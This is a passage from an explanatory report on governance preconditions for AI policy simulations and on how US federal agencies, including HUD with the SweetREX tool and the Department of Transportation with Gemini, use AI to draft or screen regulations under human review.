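The second is not to simulate populations without their participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and have a formal chance to contest the results. In the voucher town, a parent could point out at the start that childcare does not count as hours worked, which a programmer might never notice.

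The third is to simulate only with accountability. The public record should show who commissioned a simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it, and whoever commissioned it should not control the validation. Under that rule, the company that sells an agent could not be left to validate the agent's entrance test. Luo and colleagues also call for reports, updated over time, on how developers built each simulation and how officials used it.

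They are partly concerned about deliberate misuse. A simulation of immigrants' lives could help a government design better services, or find the most effective way to exclude immigrants. The list of predicted losers in an agent's forecast carries the same risk, since an official who wanted to hurt a group could use it as a guide.

The preconditions come from reasoning, not a trial, so their effect on harm is unknown. Co-design with every affected group may also be too slow for an agent that revises its rules each week. In that case, the community could help set limits on what the agent may do.

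### What US agencies have given to AI

Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, but US agencies have been quicker to use AI for drafting. The cases that follow are all American and don't show what other governments do.

In summer 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) introduced SweetREX, a tool from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). FedScoop reported on internal documents about the tool after the legal group Democracy Forward obtained them. SweetREX compares each regulation with the statute behind it, recommends what to delete and drafts the legal documents. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the tool had been used for more than 1,000 regulatory assessments at HUD and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer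 Financial Protection Bureau.

According to HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), staff make all the decisions, but the process favours deletion. Elimination is the default, and a reviewer must write three or four sentences to keep a section against the tool's advice, while one is enough to delete a section the tool recommends keeping. The slides advertise time savings of more than 90 per cent and a "basic economic impact" estimate. The nine criteria for deletion include costs to private parties and burdens on small businesses, but none concerns which tenants or homebuyers would lose protection. The reviewer guide gives no error rate for the tool's recommendations.

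When an agent deletes a rule instead of adding one, the baseline for the test is the system with the rule, and the new policy is the system without it. A tester would have to run both and look for people whom the rule had protected.

The Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write new rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the text of the regulation. Staff were expected to catch any errors, and ProPublica did not mention any trial of a drafted rule's effects.

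Other agencies have disclosed less. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the Treasury Department has reported a tool that can find regulations to rescind and can draft the documents. The department's compliance plan promises risk management and mitigation plans for high-impact uses of AI, but that commitment to a process is not a test result. Democracy Forward, which opposes the administration in court, obtained records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to pick guidance documents for repeal. It says Veterans Affairs has not disclosed the tools, the prompts or any safeguards.

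Congressional staff draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Stan (2026) reports, in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, complaints from congressional lawyers that correcting such a bill takes longer than drafting one. These complaints are informal evidence about quality, but they come from people who have to make the text work.

In all these cases AI drafts or screens and officials make the final decision, so no agent allocates money or services on its own authority. The main safeguard is human review, which works only if reviewers have the time and expertise. When ProPublica reported the Department of Transportation's plan, the department had already lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

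Courts may eventually demand more evidence. Former officials have warned that judges could overturn rules made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment argues that agencies usually buy AI under commercial purchasing rules that make it hard to compel a supplier to disclose training data or audit logs. An agency could test a drafted rule without that information by running the rule on its own records of affected households and publishing how many would lose out.
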